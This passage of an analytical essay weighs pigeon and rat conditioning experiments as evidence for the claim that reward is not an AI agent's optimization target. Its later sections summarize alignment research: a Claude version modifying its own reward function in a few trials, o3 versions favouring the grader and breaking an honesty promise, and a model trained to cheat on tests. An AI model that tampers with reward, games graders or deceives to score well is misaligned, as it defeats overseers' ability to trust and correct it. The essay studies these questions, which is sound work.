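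Such a conflict can produce steady pecking in the model, but this is weak evidence that pigeons work this way. Dayan and colleagues present the model as a teaching example and note that there are other ways to formalize the competition. They did not fit it to data from individual birds. Fitting it would prove little, since with β = 5 some value of ω will match any pecking rate from about 1 to 76 per cent. Matching the four birds in Schwartz's 1972 experiment, which pecked on between 47 and 66 per cent of trials, would require ω values of roughly 0.64 to 0.85. A better test would estimate ω for a bird in one task and use it to predict the same bird's behaviour in another.

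Dayan and colleagues expect the weight to be fairly high usually, because approaching signs of food has served animals well over a long evolutionary history. They also suggest that the weight may change with experience if the inborn response keeps failing. That could explain why some pigeons learn to refrain, though letting the weight change makes the model even harder to test against a single pecking rate.

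Their model also leaves out the waves in which individual birds' pecking rose and fell, and the experiments with more than one key. Lesaint and colleagues addressed both with a two-part model. One part plans ahead and learns that pecking cancels food. The other attaches value to objects, such as the key or the feeder, and draws the bird towards the most valuable one. When the bird doesn't peck, food follows the light and the key gains value, which makes a peck more likely next time. A peck cancels the food and lowers the key's value again, so pecking rises and falls, and neither part can control the bird permanently.

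The same mechanism explains why pigeons prefer a harmless key. When the simulated bird goes to the harmless key, food always follows, so that key keeps its value. The key that cancels food loses value whenever the bird pecks it. The planning part of the model does not favor approaching either key, so the bird pecks the more valuable one. If the keys swap functions, their values soon swap too. A pigeon could therefore switch to the harmless key by learning how well each key predicts food, even if its pecking is a Pavlovian response.

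Both models assume that a signal becomes less attractive as food follows it less often, but Heck and colleagues report that rats respond more strongly to a signal that food follows only some of the time than to one that food always follows. They add that researchers have found the same effect in other species. Under the omission rule, a pigeon that sometimes pecks makes the light an unreliable signal of food. If uncertainty makes the light more attractive to pigeons too, their pecking could help keep them pecking, at least until food becomes very rare.

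## How far the pigeons support Turner's claim

### The argument from the pigeons

No alignment writer seems to have used autoshaping or negative automaintenance in the debate over Turner's essay, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Sign-tracking has come up briefly, in a footnote to Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about the motives of future AI, finds Pavlovian experiments odd because nothing the animal does makes any difference. He thinks its behaviour is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and that this is why some rats go to the lever and others to the food tray.

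Byrnes also describes animals that lost food because they were too eager. In an experiment from 1960, rats got food at the end of a hallway only if they took long enough to arrive, and they ran too fast about half the time or more. He thinks they imagined the food, liked the idea and ran. A pigeon could likewise want food and still lose it by pecking the key.

The argument for Turner starts from the omission rule, which makes a pigeon choose between pecking the light and getting food. If we treat food as the reward and pecking as the task, this is close to the choice that defines a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*. A reward optimizer would reliably choose the food, but most of the pigeons in the 1969 study did not. They had learned to peck the light because food followed it, and they kept pecking even when this lost them food. An animal can therefore learn from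 reward, become attached to something that merely accompanied it, and pursue that thing even when doing so means losing reward.

The pigeons' behavior supports Turner's claim that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, since one counterexample is enough to show that something isn't true by definition. It also illustrates the claim that reward functions don't express goals, because nobody could work out what a pigeon wants from the omission rule, which is a reinforcement schedule. But the pigeons support Turner's forecast about AI systems only by analogy.

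### What the food strengthened

Turner wrote in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If that were all reward did, pecking should fade under the omission rule, as it does in the simulated REINFORCE bird. The pigeons kept pecking, which is evidence against both the simplest version of Turner's mechanism and simple reward maximization.

One reply is that food strengthens the pigeon's attraction to the light, not the peck itself. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) built a model of animal learning on this kind of distinction. One equation updates the value of each response to a stimulus, and another updates the value of the stimulus itself. The model reproduces the main features of both autoshaping and omission training, so learning from reward could explain the pecking even though no peck earns food.

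This reply makes the pigeons less like the systems in Turner's essay. REINFORCE doesn't learn a separate value for the light. PPO usually learns to predict reward, but it uses the prediction only as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average pressure against pecking, so a simple agent trained this way would still stop. Turner can accept this, having withdrawn the general statement that reward strengthens what came before it. But then the pigeons support the essay's conclusion, not its account of how training works.

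Rats that press levers match Turner's claim more closely than the pigeons do, because food did follow their presses. Byrnes describes rats that learned to press a lever for food while they were hungry. When they were tested after eating their fill, they still pressed it often but didn't then open the food tray. He imagines them setting off for the food, noticing that they didn't want it, and turning back. But these rats had never had that food when full, so they may have pressed because they wrongly expected to enjoy it.

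Rats trained for a very long time give better evidence, because they can keep pressing a lever even when they no longer want the food. Byrnes explains this by proposing that pressing has become attractive in itself, so the rat can press without thinking about food. Such a rat resembles the agent in Turner's essay more than a pigeon at the key does, and its pressing doesn't depend on an inborn response like the pigeon's peck.

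### Food and the reward signal

Turner's claim is about the reward signal, but the experimenters withheld food. If pecking itself triggers a reward signal in the brain, a pigeon could lose food by pecking and still collect reward, so it could even be a reward optimizer. This would fit the two-key experiment, since a bird that found both pecking and eating rewarding would choose the key that allowed both.

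Other results limit when pecking could itself be rewarding. Schwartz's pigeons did not peck at a light that signalled shock, so pecking cannot be strongly rewarding at every lit key. None of Andrews and Zentall's pigeons preferred the schedule that required pecking. But pecking might still be rewarding when the bird expects food at any moment. The experimenters who looked for a hidden reward changed what happened to the light, so they could not rule out a reward from the peck itself.

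Even if each peck triggers a reward signal, the bird may not be pecking to get that signal. An experimenter could test this by letting the pigeon choose between pecking and receiving the signal without pecking, perhaps through direct brain stimulation.

### Inborn responses and the salt-starved rats

Pigeons peck at food by instinct, so their failure to maximize food under an omission rule may come from behaviour that reward during their lifetimes did not shape. A neural network that starts from random weights has no instincts, so an omission rule might have nothing to conflict with.

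Byrnes has written about an experiment in which this part seems to be large. In 2014 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge worked with rats that had never been short of salt. A lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later, as it withdrew, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall to stay away from it. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. When the lever next appeared, this time without the saltwater, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it.

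In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes argued that an agent that learns about reward only from the rewards it has received could not have gone to the lever, because nothing good had ever followed it. He concluded that this rules out every model-free method. He proposed instead that the rat learns to expect salt when the lever appears. An inborn circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem responds to that expectation, and its response depends on whether the body needs salt. If it does, the circuit encourages whatever the rat is thinking of doing. The rat is paying attention to the lever, so it goes there.

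Byrnes later added that gnawing the lever is pointless, because the lever never controlled the saltwater. Like the pigeons, then, the rats act on a signal in a way that doesn't bring them what it signals. Byrnes also allows for a less surprising explanation, that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, tasted a little in their feed, and generalized from that.

Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In another experiment that Byrnes describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When they were thirsty, they did not favour the lever unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference. The saltwater arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas these rats had to walk over to their drink. An inborn response to an expected reward may work only when the reward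 is about to arrive, as it is for a pigeon whose key is lit for a few seconds.

In *I wonder how the following behavioral patterns fit into Shard Theory*, a questioner asked how shard theory could account for the salt-starved rats, and also mentioned mammals that avoid the young of their species until they give birth, then immediately care for their own. A reply conceded that "hardcoded" explanations predict both cases better than shard theory, and that a version of shard theory based purely on learning "loses points" here.

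The concession is about where motives come from, and it doesn't imply that the rats were trying to maximize reward. But it weakens the inference from animals to AI, because the more of an animal's behaviour comes from evolution, the less we can learn from it about training by reward.

Language models don't start reinforcement learning from scratch either. They have already learned many habits from text, and some of these might persist even when they lead to less reward, as the pigeons' pecking does. But the models also learn the concept of reward from that text, which is one reason Turner now considers reward optimization more likely.

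### Reflexes and plans

In the model by Dayan and colleagues, the pigeon has learned that pecking loses food but lacks the control to stop. Turner's robot foresees how pressing the reward button would change it, and it needs a good deal of control to act on that foresight and avoid the button. A planning agent that wanted food and could act on its plans would stop pecking, so the pigeons are weak evidence about what such an agent would want.

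A study of people suggests a similar limit. *Pavlovian sign- and goal-tracking in humans reflects model-free and model-based learning* compares how people learn, using eye-tracking, brain imaging and computational models. Some learned a summary value for each cue from reward prediction errors, the model-free pattern that the researchers link to sign-tracking. Others learned a model of which events follow which, the pattern they link to goal-tracking. If attraction to signals comes mainly from model-free learning, it may matter less in agents that plan well.

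But an agent that plans still needs a way to judge the outcomes of its plans. It may judge them by values that past reward has shaped, and these may favour something other than reward. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent might stay out of the maze because it foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries instead.

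Another commenter called this combination bizarre. An agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, so the commenter expected it to go for the blueberry. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, would do so. The choice depends on whether the agent judges the blueberry by the reward it predicts or by its existing taste for raspberries. Omission training cannot settle this, because a pigeon may peck by reflex regardless of what it values.

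### The critics' case

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected to Turner's essay because training selects for whatever scores best. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. The two policies nearly always differ a little in practice. For example, an AI that people rate could usually score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. Christiano therefore expects training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time, even if the system never finds a special opportunity such as an exposed reward button.

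Turner replied that a higher score is a reason to expect such a policy but does not explain how training would produce it. Christiano also thinks Turner's comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because people do want healthy descendants fairly strongly, and further selection would probably strengthen that desire.

The pigeons seem to be a counterexample to Christiano's expectation, since many kept pecking although refraining would have brought them more food. But Christiano also objects that human brains contain much besides a search for rewarding policies, so he doesn't find it very informative that people don't pursue reward. This objection applies to pigeons too. Their brains also contain more than such a search, and their feeding response may be exactly what keeps them from adopting the more rewarding policy.

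Byrnes agreed with part of Turner's case but preferred a weaker conclusion, that the agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. He would also limit the claim to planning agents whose learning resembles that of people. Early in training, reward and completing the task go together, so an agent might come to like either one or both. If it comes to like the task and is clever enough, it may avoid situations in which the two no longer go together, as people avoid addictive drugs. Christiano answered that such avoidance helps only if reward and the task match almost perfectly in ordinary situations, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

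The pigeon results support Byrnes's wording better than Turner's. Byrnes's "won't necessarily" requires only that an animal can learn from reward without reliably maximizing it, and the pigeons did. The results cannot establish that most systems will turn out this way, and even among the pigeons, P19 collected nearly all its food.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, disputes the limit Turner placed on the essay in 2023. Gwern argues that a model-free training method can produce a network that does its own planning. In Gwern's example, a gambling machine has two arms, and only the left one pays. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to choose left, and if the arms swap after training stops, it keeps choosing left forever. But if the network can also see its past rewards, and the arms swapped many times during training, it learns a procedure for finding reward. After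 the next swap, it may try the wrong arm about five times and then switch, without any further training.

The example shows that using REINFORCE doesn't guarantee a network that only repeats actions that were rewarded before. However, pulling the rewarded arm is the whole task in this game, so we can't tell whether the network optimizes for the reward signal or only for pulling the right arm. To meet Turner's definition, it would have to choose the signal when the two conflict. The pigeons that moved their pecks when two keys swapped roles are a looser parallel, since they were still learning and could have switched without any planning.

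### Tests on language models

Researchers can give a language model the kind of choice that Turner's definition requires. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic's researchers tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for the forecast that training won't spontaneously produce reward optimizers. The result isn't evidence for or against the claims about definitions and goals, and it comes from a 2024 model.

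A model can also optimize reward without tampering, by choosing actions because they score well. Turner acknowledges that this is harder to test. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", the phrase may only refer to doing the job well. The model may also be imitating stories about AI, or pursuing reward either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when their beliefs change about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please users. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's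 documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The researchers put the information in documents instead of the prompt because models can recognize a prompt like that as a test. They first checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

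They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences across 14 coding evaluations. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

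| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed honesty was to its advantage. A separate experiment compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

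These results are some evidence against Turner's forecast, but they don't meet its criteria. The o3 models were sensitive to what the grader rewarded, and some of their written reasoning was explicitly about satisfying it. In the promise test, the late version usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which looks like choosing reward over the task. But Turner's criteria require such choices across varied tasks, as well as attempts to influence the reward signal itself, and keeping a promise is not such an attempt. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to another goal. The results give more support to the claim about definitions, because the early and late versions came from the same training run but differed in how closely they followed the grader. Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement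 learning is therefore not enough to tell what it pursues. The experiment doesn't test the claim about goals, which concerns how to interpret reward functions.

The late version of o3 also differs from a persistent pigeon in that its behaviour changed when its beliefs about what was rewarded changed. In the model by Dayan and colleagues, a correct belief about pecking isn't enough to stop the bird from doing it.

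Researchers have also begun to work out mathematically when reward-seeking should spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a small simulated system in which every action has a fixed score s for some trait. If T is the average level of the trait, a training step changes it by

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Here ω is an action's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when actions with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose two actions are equally likely, and only the first has the trait. If training makes the first 1.2 times as likely and the second 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1, and the probability of choosing an action with the trait rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The trait need not cause the reward, which makes precise Turner's point that selecting for reward equally selects for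 whatever accompanies it, including a liking for red things.

The same reasoning can favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what earns reward can help in every task, while a habit that suits one task is no help in another. With enough diversity, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

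Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it both in theory and on real language models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This makes the pigeons less relevant to Turner's forecast, since a bird that faces one key for a thousand trials gets very little variety.

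Training an AI towards high scores still won't necessarily make it care about the reward signal itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.
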